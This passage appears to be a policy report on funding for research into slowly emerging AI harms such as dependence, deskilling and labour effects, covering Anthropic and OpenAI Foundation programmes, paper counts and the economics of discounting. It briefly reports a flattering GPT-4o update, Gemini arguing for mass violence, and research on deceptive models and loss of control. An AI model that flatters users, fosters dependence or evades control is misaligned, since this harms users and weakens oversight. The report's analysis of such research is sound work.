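Anthropic's grants on psychological effects are larger. It is offering $5 million for independent evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing, along with access to its models and technical support. According to ICTworks, a typical grant is $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the $5 million would pay for between three and ten teams. Anthropic will not veto or delay findings. The teams must disclose their funding and publish their evaluations as open source, so other developers can run the same tests on their own models.

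Possible topics include harmful emotional dependence and whether an assistant encourages people to keep talking when that is not in their interest. Anthropic wants the tests to reflect long conversations, because a user may not mention thoughts of self-harm at the start. It also wants them to count excessive caution as a failure, and asks teams to check automated grading against experts' judgement. These requirements are sensible for testing an assistant, but someone else would still have to pay for trials that connect the assistant's behaviour to users' wellbeing.

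Anthropic has made a much bigger commitment on the economy. Its original Economic Futures Research Awards ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, and Anthropic asked recipients to share their findings within six months. The company found it hard to manage many small grants. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes $350 million in new commitments, which the company announced in 2026 alongside its economic policy proposals. Of this, $200 million was for a new research fund.

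Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says most projects will receive between $5 million and $30 million. At those sizes, $200 million would pay for seven to 40 projects. Even $5 million is more than twice the $2.24 million estimated earlier for a year-long trial with about 4,500 recruits, so this is one of the few funds that could easily afford such a study.

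Several of the suggested projects are also long or ambitious enough to provide evidence about slow harms. Researchers could randomly assign different AI systems to firms or teams and see which ways of working help people develop expertise. They could test apprenticeships for young professionals whose usual first tasks are now done by AI. An education project could follow students into the job market, and a pilot that gives people an income for several years could measure family stability and civic participation as well as employment. Anthropic notes that existing evidence on AI in the workplace is "observational and short-term", which is also the main weakness of the employment studies described above.

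But the fund is mainly for testing remedies, and a trial of a remedy often cannot show whether AI caused the problem. Suppose researchers take 10,000 displaced office workers, offer retraining to 5,000 chosen at random, and follow both groups for three years. The comparison would show whether retraining raises pay. The 5,000 who were not offered it would provide a valuable record of how such workers fare as AI spreads, but there would be no similar group in an economy without AI to compare them with. The projects that randomly assign AI systems within firms come closer to measuring AI's own effects.

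Anthropic will not directly fund anything below $1 million, which could exclude some worthwhile studies, and individuals cannot apply in a personal capacity. A university team that needed $700,000 to test the same doctors every few months for three years would fall below the limit. It might still get money through a larger organisation, because Anthropic is interested in partners that could run a programme of small pilots. The agenda sets no maximum length for projects, and researchers are asked to publish what they learn at key milestones. This would suit a long study, since a team could report after each round of measurement.

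Companies have also pooled their money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2023 it began an AI Safety Fund with over $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. The fund now appears to be winding down, so it is unlikely to support long studies. Companies still join jointly funded calls for research proposals run by others. Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, has committed $5 million of its own.

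### Gifts of computing power and model access

Some companies give a single figure for cash and computing power combined. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI's NextGenAI programme would provide $50 million in funding, computing infrastructure and model credits to academics at 15 research institutions. That averages $3.3 million per institution, but a university can't pay a survey team with credits, so the split between cash and credits matters as much as the total.

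NVIDIA, whose chips train many of the largest AI models, is giving computing power valued at $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety of AI agents. Few grants in this field last that long. Researchers could use the computing power to run very large simulations of agents that trade, negotiate or share information, and repeat them as new models appear to see whether collusion becomes more common.

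The same gift of credits would help a study of people much less. In the year-long trial costed earlier, most of the money would go to participants, and free use of the model would save less than a fifth of the total. Credits would help a great deal with a test that runs hundreds of scripted conversations on every new version of an assistant, because model use could be one of its largest expenses.

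Credits probably also cost the company less than their stated value. A company that gives away model use normally priced at $1 million gives up $1 million only if the researchers would otherwise have bought it. If they wouldn't have, the cost is whatever the company spends on running the model. Totals that add credits to cash at full value may therefore overstate what the company has given up, although the credits may be worth their full price to a researcher who needs them.

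### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's mental health and policy grants come from the company. The OpenAI Foundation, a separate non-profit that controls the company, has its own grant programmes. It owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). *From Carnegie to Claude* (AFP, 2026) reports that the stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment.

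The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to two programmes, one on life sciences and one on what it calls AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives no deadline for this money beyond "the years ahead". In early 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including some money for jobs and community organisations. Even if all of that counted towards the larger commitment, spending $25 billion at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

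The Foundation's first large grants, worth $100 million, went to life sciences in April 2026. Its resilience programme started later under Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The programme initially covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would soon announce them.

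Of the four, the work on young people is the closest to slow risks. Zaremba wants independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships with other people, and says the results should guide product design, safety standards and decisions by schools and families. These effects can take years to appear. For example, a researcher might follow a group of eleven-year-olds until they leave school, and each year measure their friendships and their ability to write without help. A one-year grant could pay for little more than the first round of tests.

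Zaremba did not say how the $130 million would be divided. If a tenth went to studies of young people, that would be $13 million, more than five times the cost of the year-long trial. But much of the money could go to other subjects, because Zaremba also describes plans for protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and cyberdefence, which could be very expensive. The model-safety work includes independent testing and focuses mainly on models that deceive people or escape control. Some of those tests could be repeated over long conversations, but the Foundation has not said they will be.

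The Foundation had published no list of its resilience grants by 1 November 2026, according to Manifund. It also had no way for researchers to apply for AI safety funding, and had publicly named only three people on the resilience team. A team that wanted to study children for seven years would have to wait for the Foundation to find it, and could not tell from earlier grants what kinds of study the Foundation prefers. The Foundation was hiring for 15 roles, two of them on resilience, so this could change quickly.

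The Foundation treats the economic effects of AI as part of resilience but runs a separate $250 million programme on them, called Jobs and Economic Futures. Taylor says the Foundation has consulted unions, small business owners and leading economists, and intends to pay for "practical solutions". That wording suggests some of the money will go to services or pilot projects rather than measurement. Grantees can do both if they collect data before they start helping people and continue afterwards.

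### Anthropic's public benefit fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before it listed on the stock market, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), says the company has since contributed 846.84 million shares, and that the baseline is the price at which it first sold shares to the public.

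Those shares were worth $59–66 billion at the price range Anthropic gave two days before the listing. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $75 billion. In October, when investors hoped for a $2 trillion valuation, news reports had put the stake at $100 billion. The value of a commitment in shares can rise or fall by tens of billions of dollars before the fund makes any grants.

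The optional additions could be just as large. If the baseline value were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion would allow the board to add 2% of the company, worth $45 billion, to the fund's stake. If each further step also required a rise of half the baseline value, the company would reach the second step at $3 trillion. The fund's stake could then be 9%, or $270 billion, if the board approved both additions and the fund had not sold or given away any shares.

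Anthropic's statement describes the fund's purposes broadly. The fund might make large donations to non-profit organisations or give money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic's main example is AI's effect on the labour market, for which it says the existing $200 million research commitment may not be enough. Olson notes that the company has not said what "bolder approaches" it has in mind or whether workers harmed by AI would receive payments. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

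AI safety research may not be a major use of the fund. Anthropic says it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because this work has commercial value as well as public benefit. By that reasoning, the fund would be better suited to work that helps the public but earns Anthropic nothing. A long study of how AI assistants affect loneliness could qualify, particularly if it covered rival companies' products, though Anthropic has not said it will fund one.

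Anthropic has also kept control of the fund, which is a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. Anthropic says this makes it easier to switch between different kinds of giving. An American private foundation must generally give away at least about 5% of its assets every year and make its tax returns public, but an LLC does not have to do either. On $75 billion, that minimum would be $3.75 billion a year, around nine times the AI giving on Coefficient Giving's public list for 2025. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told AFP that the drawback of an LLC is that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

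Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's board will decide on the additional shares. According to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors through a company they own. The trustees can therefore influence the size of the fund, but that does not give them a direct role in choosing its grants.

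Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, expects the real test to come if serving the public becomes costly. A board decision on whether to give up another 2% of the company would be an early test.

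The co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Anthropic has also matched donations by some early employees at three to one, and says about half of its staff take part in donation matching. Together with the fund, these commitments cover roughly a fifth of the company. The founders' pledges and the matching programme would therefore send about 15% of Anthropic's shares to good causes, worth some $225 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

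Donors could give this money to almost any cause. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good. AFP reports that the movement favours causes such as AI safety and global health because their impact can be measured. Slowly emerging risks are part of AI safety, but their effects are unusually hard to measure, so donors who insist on measurable impact may give elsewhere until researchers have better evidence.

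## Is research on slow risks underfunded, and why might it be?

Research on slow risks is underfunded if an extra dollar would do more good there than where donors would otherwise spend it. A small budget doesn't prove this, because some subjects deserve only a little money. Most of the direct evidence of neglect comes from counts of papers, which suggest that few AI researchers study people at all, let alone for long periods. Economic theory gives better reasons to expect too little spending, at least by companies.

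### Why nobody has a total

Funders report their money by recipient or broad cause, so their figures don't separate slow risks from fast ones. Manifund, for example, lists AI safety funders by organisation. A single grant to a university laboratory might pay for both a one-day security test and a year-long survey. AI companies don't publish budgets for their own research on slow risks, so outsiders can't count that spending either.

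Any total would also depend heavily on how slow-risk research is defined. Counting only company grants for research on psychological effects would give $7 million, made up of Anthropic's $5 million programme on wellbeing and OpenAI's $2 million one on mental health. Including economic effects would add Anthropic's $200 million research fund and raise the total to $207 million, about 30 times as much. Much of that money is for testing remedies, so counting only research on detecting harm would exclude most of it.

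Definitions change, too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives societal resilience its own section, which it did not have the year before. A funder that adopted the new heading could report growth in this area by relabelling old grants.

Other comparisons cover AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, estimates that technical safety research receives roughly $100 million a year, but that figure is now badly out of date. Bengio and colleagues note that known spending on resilience is small compared with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. None of these figures separates slow risks from other AI risks or shows what additional funding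 would achieve.

The UK's Systemic Safety Grants offer a more direct clue, because 62 shortlisted proposals did not win a grant. Funding them all would have cost up to £12.4 million, at the maximum of £200,000 each. The programme may not have had enough money for all the good projects, but the panel could also have thought many of the 62 were weak, and some probably had little to do with slow harms.

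### What counts of papers show

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" or "GPT". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected publications from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

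To find research on safety and reliability, they first kept papers with words such as "bias", "risk" or "evaluation", which roughly halved the set. They then used an OpenAI model to help pick out the relevant papers and sort them into eight categories. That left 1,178 papers, 795 with authors at the universities and 383 with authors at the companies. For most comparisons they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper.

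Strauss and colleagues separately searched all the generative AI papers for keywords on eight subjects where they thought the risks of real-world use were high, including medicine, finance, misinformation and AI's influence on behaviour. After the adjustment for authorship, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output) matched. Only six company papers and 16 university papers were about behaviour, and none of those covered addiction or the relationships people form with AI.

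The 4% and 6% figures are only a rough guide to how much research concerns effects after release. The search could match the word "financial" in a paper that used a language model to read financial reports but didn't study any harm, and only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. The search could also miss relevant work, because its behavioural terms included "sycophancy" and "addictive" but not "loneliness" or "deskilling". Strauss and colleagues had AI models examine the papers on testing and evaluation, and estimated that 15–35% dealt substantively with use after release. None of these figures measures how many studies followed people for months.

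Paper counts are an even weaker measure of funding. Suppose one team spends $2.24 million on a year-long trial and publishes one paper, while ten other teams spend $50,000 each on tests of AI models and publish one paper each. The trial accounts for 9% of the papers and 82% of the spending. Companies may also pay for research they never publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that Google DeepMind was publishing less, possibly for competitive reasons.

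*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a newer and larger count, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook AI ethics. But hardly any safety papers studied people or used evidence from AI systems in public use. The last row of the table combines AI safety and AI ethics.

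| Field | Papers | Studied people | Used evidence from deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2,182 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| AI ethics | 4,226 | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Both | 6,408 | about 7.3% | about 3.4% |

Research on people looks almost seven times as common if the definition of safety includes ethics. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, and call their choice of definitions the study's main design decision. Even so, only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risks, deceptive models or methods of controlling them. Most of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them. Some of the most discussed catastrophic risks therefore also get little attention at these conferences, so the count doesn't show that research on fast risks displaces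 research on slow ones there.

The choice of conferences matters too, because all ten specialise in AI, its ethics or its social effects, and economists and psychologists often publish elsewhere. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that long-term research on people's use of AI has become active in psychology and human-computer interaction, but not among researchers who build language models. It cites one study that lasted 12 weeks, three to four times as long as the main chatbot trials described earlier. This suggests that some of the apparent neglect reflects a division of labour between fields.

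Reviews of particular subjects still find few long studies. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of generative AI and human skill, reports that most experiments used short tasks, educational settings or a single occupation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, along with 248 later sources, and found that developers reported little about social impact. The study covered properties of the models, such as bias and energy use, but left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model. Slow harms can therefore be missing even from a large survey of social impact.

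Together, the counts are evidence that repeated measurement of people and institutions is neglected, but they can't be used to estimate the funding shortfall in dollars.

### Why companies may spend too little

Research findings are a public good. One company can use a finding without using it up, and once the finding is published, its rivals can use it too. If a company spends $5 million to learn which design makes users less dependent on a chatbot, its competitors can copy the design for free. Fist and colleagues note that markets tend to undersupply public goods. A company can keep its results secret, but then the public benefits less from them.

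Much of the harm also falls on people other than the developer, which economists call an externality. If an assistant slowly weakens its users' skills, most of the harm falls on the users, their employers and their clients. Strauss and colleagues add that a company may lose customers or attract regulation if it studies such harms thoroughly and publishes its findings. Reuel and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed gave low priority to reporting on social impact unless it helped them sell a product or comply with a rule.

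Finally, the benefits come late. Companies and governments compare costs now with benefits later by discounting, which means dividing a future sum by a factor that grows each year. If a harm of size H will happen in T years, a decision-maker who bears a share s of it and discounts at a rate r values it today at

V = s × H / (1 + r)ᵀ.

For an imaginary harm of $1 billion in 15 years, the results are as follows.

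| Who values the harm | Share borne | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | All | 3% | $642 million |
| A company liable for everything | All | 15% | $123 million |
| A patient company | One tenth | 3% | $64 million |
| An ordinary company | One tenth | 15% | $12 million |

The ordinary company values preventing the harm at about 1/52 of what it is worth to society. A factor of ten comes from harm that falls on other people, and a factor of about five from the company's higher discount rate. A $10 million study with a 10% chance of preventing the harm would be worth $64 million to society but only $1.2 million to the company, so the company would sensibly refuse to pay for it.

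Discounting also makes companies favour research on fast harms. If the same harm were due in one year, the ordinary company would value it at $87 million, seven times as much as if it were due in 15 years. Society would value the earlier harm only 1.5 times as much as the later one.

A discount rate of 15% is high but not absurd. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the rates that large companies mention in calls with financial analysts. These averaged three percentage points above the companies' cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders expect. In the United States, the gap between these rates and companies' own estimates of their cost of capital had reached five points by 2020. At a rate of 12%, the ordinary company would value the harm at $18 million rather than $12 million, which hardly changes the conclusion. Liability would make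 a bigger difference. If courts made the company pay for half the harm, the company would value it at $61 million, even at a 15% rate.

Cancer research provides evidence that companies avoid slow projects. Companies put far more money into drugs for late-stage cancers than for early-stage ones. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams noted that trials are much shorter for late-stage cancers, because researchers can soon see whether a drug helps very ill patients live longer. For early-stage cancers, this can take ten years or more. The patent term usually starts before the trial does, so a long trial also leaves less time to sell the drug without competition.

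This might have happened because drugs for early-stage cancer are harder to invent. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. Trials for these blood cancers can use a surrogate endpoint, an early biological sign that predicts survival, so trials for early-stage disease need not take longer. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival from these diseases improved between 1973 and 2003 for both more and less deadly forms. For other cancers, the gains were concentrated among the deadlier ones. We would expect this pattern if long trials were discouraging investment.

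The same reasoning probably applies to AI, but a drug company at least has a product to sell after a long trial, while a company that studies loneliness among its users may find only a reason to change its product. Surrogate endpoints could also help with AI. If long studies showed that scores on a one-hour test of an assistant predict dependence a year later, companies could use the test as a surrogate endpoint. But somebody would have to pay for the long studies first, and a company would have little reason to volunteer.

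### Why philanthropy may share the bias

Foundations don't have to earn a profit, so they could pay for what companies neglect, but many of their grants are too short for studies of slow harms. BlueDot Impact's seed grants, for example, last 6–12 months. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Manifund estimates gave about $15 million in 2025, aims to fill time-sensitive gaps quickly. A funder that wants to see results before it renews a grant will also tend to prefer a new test of a model over the second year of a survey.

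Beliefs about when very powerful AI will arrive can have the same effect as a high discount rate. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance each year that such AI will arrive and make a study's results useless. A study that reports in one year then has an 80% chance of being useful, and one that reports in five years has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The donor could care a great deal about slow harms and still choose the shorter study.

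Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. The head of this grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before and wants faster decisions. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. But its other AI teams plan for a range of timelines, and the head thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI developed slowly. Coefficient also renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Epoch is adding research on the economics of AI, which could help with one slow risk.

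A funder's scope can also exclude slow harms. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders who will pursue "social good that the markets won't provide". Research on slow harms seems to fit that description, given the economic argument above, but the programme's filter for catastrophic risk would probably exclude the smaller harms, however strong the economic case for studying them. This limit is reasonable for one programme, but it leaves a funding gap if most large donors set the same one.

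A shortage of grantmakers may matter as much as a shortage of money. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Extra donations will go unspent if nobody is available to assess proposals. This shortage could affect slow risks more than other subjects, because a specialist in AI models may not know how to judge a long study of schoolchildren.

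### The case for putting fast risks first

Even if slow risks receive too little funding, the next dollar may be better spent on other risks. An AI catastrophe within a few years could kill many people, and it might leave nobody to benefit from a study finished in 2040. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the argument for acting early mathematically. In its model, an AI company divides its computing power among safety research, work on more capable AI, and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger in every later month, so earlier research reduces the danger for longer.

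The main scenario has 18 months of rapid progress and a 75% chance of losing control of AI. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, cuts that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These numbers follow from the scenario's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show why a donor who expects such a period soon would want to spend quickly.

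But Gan does not compare fast risks with slow ones. The model leaves out harms that build up over years, and in it, the danger ends when rapid progress ends. Gan's reasoning about early knowledge also applies to slow harms. Suppose a harm costs $100 million a year for ten years and research could halve that yearly cost. Ignoring discounting, a finding after one year would prevent $450 million of harm, compared with $250 million after five years.

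The possibility of catastrophe doesn't make slow harms negligible either. If there is a 25% chance that society won't survive to experience the $1 billion harm, the harm's present value falls from $642 million to $481 million. The case for prioritizing fast risks therefore depends mainly on how much worse they are and how much the next dollar would reduce them. It is weaker where work on fast risks already has more money than its staff can spend well. It also fails if a slow harm makes a fast one more likely, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis suggests, or if the money comes from donors who would never have spent it on catastrophes.

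Waiting could also save money, because AI may soon make research much cheaper. Silva and Oduro's count is an early example, since reading and sorting 69,290 abstracts by hand would have taken a very long time. AI could also analyse interviews, run simulations and check statistics cheaply. But in the year-long trial costed earlier, $400 of the $500 per recruit went to the participants. If AI made everything else free, the trial would still cost about $1.8 million and take a year.

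Whether to delay a study depends on whether the savings exceed the avoidable harm that occurs in the meantime. Suppose a study costs $10 million today and would cost $2 million in five years, and its results would prevent a tenth of some harm. If the harm is $10 million a year, waiting saves $8 million and allows $5 million of avoidable harm, so waiting is better. If the harm is $100 million a year, waiting allows $50 million of avoidable harm, so waiting is worse. The argument for waiting fails for baseline data, because no future AI can test people as they were before they started using AI. A sensible compromise would be to collect the baseline data now and leave the most expensive analysis until later.

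The last argument is that a slow harm leaves time to correct it, whereas a sudden catastrophe may not. This is convincing when people can see the harm, know what is causing it and can still reverse it. If experienced doctors begin to miss more polyps, for example, a hospital can schedule regular procedures without AI and check whether their detection rates recover.

A change is much harder to correct once people and institutions have adapted to it. Fist and colleagues argue that AI development depends heavily on the order in which things happen, so an early choice can limit later ones. Their examples are about technology, but the same can be true of skills. If a hospital's trainees have relied on AI since their first week, they have no earlier skill to recover. They would have to learn from older colleagues, some of whom may have retired by the time anyone notices the problem.

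## What can companies offer that outside funders cannot?

AI companies have weak incentives to study slow harms, but they control much of what such studies need. They hold the records of what people tell their assistants, can test models before anyone else uses them, and can give different users different versions of a product. They also have a lot of computing power and can change a product that proves harmful. A foundation can't buy most of this. How much these advantages justify letting companies lead the research depends on whether companies use them and whether they could share them.

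### Access to users and models

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant's memory of past conversations makes people depend on it more for personal advice. Either answer is plausible. Li and colleagues point out that remembering a user's preference can improve later recommendations, but that a mistaken assumption can also persist. A year-long study would need the following steps.

| Step | With the company's access | Without it |
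|---|---|---|
| Find participants | Invite a random sample of new users, and check how those who refuse differ from those who agree | Advertise, or pay a survey panel, and rely on volunteers |
| Assign the feature | Switch memory on or off at random | Ask half the participants to switch it off, or build a separate chatbot |
| Keep the product stable | Use one version for both groups, or stagger the updates | Use a dated version for as long as the supplier offers it |
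| Record use | Link each person's sessions over the year, with the settings in force | Ask participants to export their conversations or keep a diary |
| Measure the outcome | Combine the records with surveys | Rely mostly on surveys and tests |
| Follow people who leave | See that they have stopped, but not why | Keep contacting them, whatever they use instead |

Control over the feature is the most important thing companies can offer. Outside researchers can ask people to switch memory off, but some will ignore the request, and some people in the other group will switch it off anyway. If memory use differs by only 30 percentage points between the groups, a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations shrinks to an average difference of 0.03. The study then needs 1,570 / 0.3², or about 17,400 people per group, instead of 1,570. At the costs used earlier for a year-long trial, this raises the total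 from $2.24 million to about $25 million. Researchers can avoid this problem by building their own chatbot, but participants may treat it differently from their usual assistant, which they can also keep using.

A company can also detect much smaller effects. A study with 39,200 people per group could detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and both groups together would make up less than 0.1% of the users of an assistant with 100 million users. This would be cheap for anything that appears in the company's records, such as how often people ask for personal advice. To measure loneliness, the company would have to survey people, which would cost about as much as it would for a university.

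No company should deliberately expose people to a feature it believes is harmful. But a company that already plans to introduce memory can randomly choose which users get it first and compare the groups until everyone has it. It would probably lose some business by withholding a popular feature from some users for a year.

Conversation records lack some information that collecting more of them would not supply. Li and colleagues list the user's interpretation, other sources of advice and events outside the system among the things these records leave out. Someone who stops asking an assistant about their marriage may have become more independent, got divorced or switched to a rival's product. The company would see the same drop in all three cases, whereas researchers who kept in touch with the person could ask what had happened. This is a particular problem for studies of dependence, because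 a person may depend on AI while using several companies' assistants.

Early access to models helps answer a narrower set of questions. Before release, when outsiders usually haven't seen a new model, a company can run hundreds of long scripted conversations with it and correct a tendency to flatter people. But nobody has used an unreleased model for a year, so these tests can't show how prolonged use affects people.

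The main weakness of the access argument is that companies can share access. OpenAI shared some in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who came from both the company and a university. Outsiders may still get less than they need. METR, an independent evaluator, recently assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check the conclusions.

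Working inside a company doesn't guarantee full access. Privacy restrictions kept Sharma and colleagues from linking one person's conversations with Claude over time, even though two of them worked at Anthropic. A company running the memory study would probably need users' permission to link their sessions. An outside team could ask for the same permission if the company cooperated, whether by choice or because the law required it.

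### Money and computing power

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, are speeding up the company's research. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. At that rate, one researcher's agents would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days.

Few academic grants could match this. The UK's Systemic Safety Grants were worth at most £200,000 each (about $260,000 at $1.30 to the pound), which would cover 108 days of AI use at that rate and leave nothing for salaries. OpenAI's own policy grants average about $71,000 in cash, enough for 30 days. Even the $1.5 million that AI Forge offers per project would support only two or three researchers for a year.

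The gap is probably still growing. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks the recent growth in researchers' use at the same list prices. The Rundown AI reports that each day, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per OpenAI researcher, eleven times as much as before. In a survey, 101 people considered how much of their team they would give up in return for using frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%.

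These figures show what a company could afford to spend on slow harms, but not what it does spend. OpenAI's researchers use the agents to develop new models. The list price also overstates the company's own cost, and a long running time doesn't guarantee good output. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

Computing power is also less of an obstacle for this subject than for most AI research. The test of 200 scripts with 100 messages each would produce 400,000 replies if every script were run ten times with memory on and ten times with it off. At five cents per reply, that would cost $20,000 for each new version of an assistant. A university with a modest grant could afford this, although an OpenAI researcher would use that much AI in less than nine working days.

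Studies of people instead need cash to pay participants. At $500 per recruit, $2,400 would pay for fewer than five people. A year of AI use for four researchers, at $2.4 million, is worth more than the whole year-long trial, but a university can't pay participants with AI use. A company could easily fund such a trial, and so could several of the foundations described earlier.

OpenAI argues that frontier laboratories are in a "unique position" to do alignment research that depends on advanced models and a lot of computing power. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The argument is convincing for experiments that require training a large model many times, but much less so for a five-year study of whether doctors keep their skills, where the scarce resources are doctors' time and hospitals' cooperation.

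### The power to change a product

A team inside a company that finds its chatbot makes people lonelier can ask for a change the same week, while an academic with the same finding can publish a paper and hope that the developer reads it. Speed matters when a product is popular. If a feature harmed one in 1,000 of its 100 million users each year, it would harm another 100,000 people during an extra year of peer review and persuasion.

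Only a developer can withdraw an update to its model, as OpenAI began to do within days of releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. But the public already had the update by then, and OpenAI had released it despite employing researchers who studied emotional reliance.

Findings from outside researchers can change products too. For example, a test by FAR.AI led Google to make Gemini much less likely to argue for mass violence. FAR.AI had no control over Gemini, but its result was clear enough for Google to act on.

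Both faults were visible in the model's replies, which made them easier to fix. Neither case involved a study that followed people for months. Li and colleagues note that a failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and assign to a team, while a concern that requires long observation may be hard to fit into the same workflow. If an in-house survey suggests that users have become slightly lonelier over a year, the researchers have no faulty reply to show an engineer.

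The company may also dislike the remedy, because making an assistant less flattering risks losing users to a competitor. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots, most picked the one that affirmed them. An executive will therefore probably want stronger evidence than a small difference in a survey before making the change.

A company could make its power to act on research more valuable by committing to use it. Before a study begins, the company could decide which result would require a change and name the person responsible for making that change. For the memory study, that result might be a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in people's willingness to ask friends for advice. Setting the threshold in advance would make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the effect was too small to matter.

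### Who should pay?

Companies earn money from products that may be harmful, so it seems fair that they should pay to find out whether they are. Otherwise, users bear any harm while taxpayers and donors pay for the research. Environmental policy has a similar rule, the polluter-pays principle.

Users are partly responsible for how they use an assistant, but the company shapes their choices. Li and colleagues observe that social media platforms influence which options people see and what feedback they get, and that a harmful pattern can emerge even if nobody intends it. With an AI assistant, the developer decides how it responds, what it remembers and what its training rewards, and can change all of these far more easily than a user can.

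Uncertainty about harm is a good reason to make a company pay for research, because the company created that uncertainty by releasing a product before anyone could know its long-term effects. The company might object that nobody has shown the harm exists, and a study of slow AI harms may find nothing, whereas inspectors can measure a chemical spill. This objection is a reason not to make the company pay compensation yet.

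Dividing the cost among companies is harder. If someone uses three assistants over five years and loses confidence in their own judgement, a study probably couldn't establish how much each assistant contributed. Companies could instead split the cost by hours of use, so a company with 60% of the use would pay $6 million of a $10 million programme. That method would miss models that people download and run themselves, because the developers may have no record of their use.

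Voluntary payments may also be too small. Fist and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the risks to the public could far exceed companies' private incentives to prevent misuse of AI. They are concerned with sudden dangers such as cyber-attacks and engineered pathogens, but the mismatch could easily be worse for harms that are harder to trace to a company.

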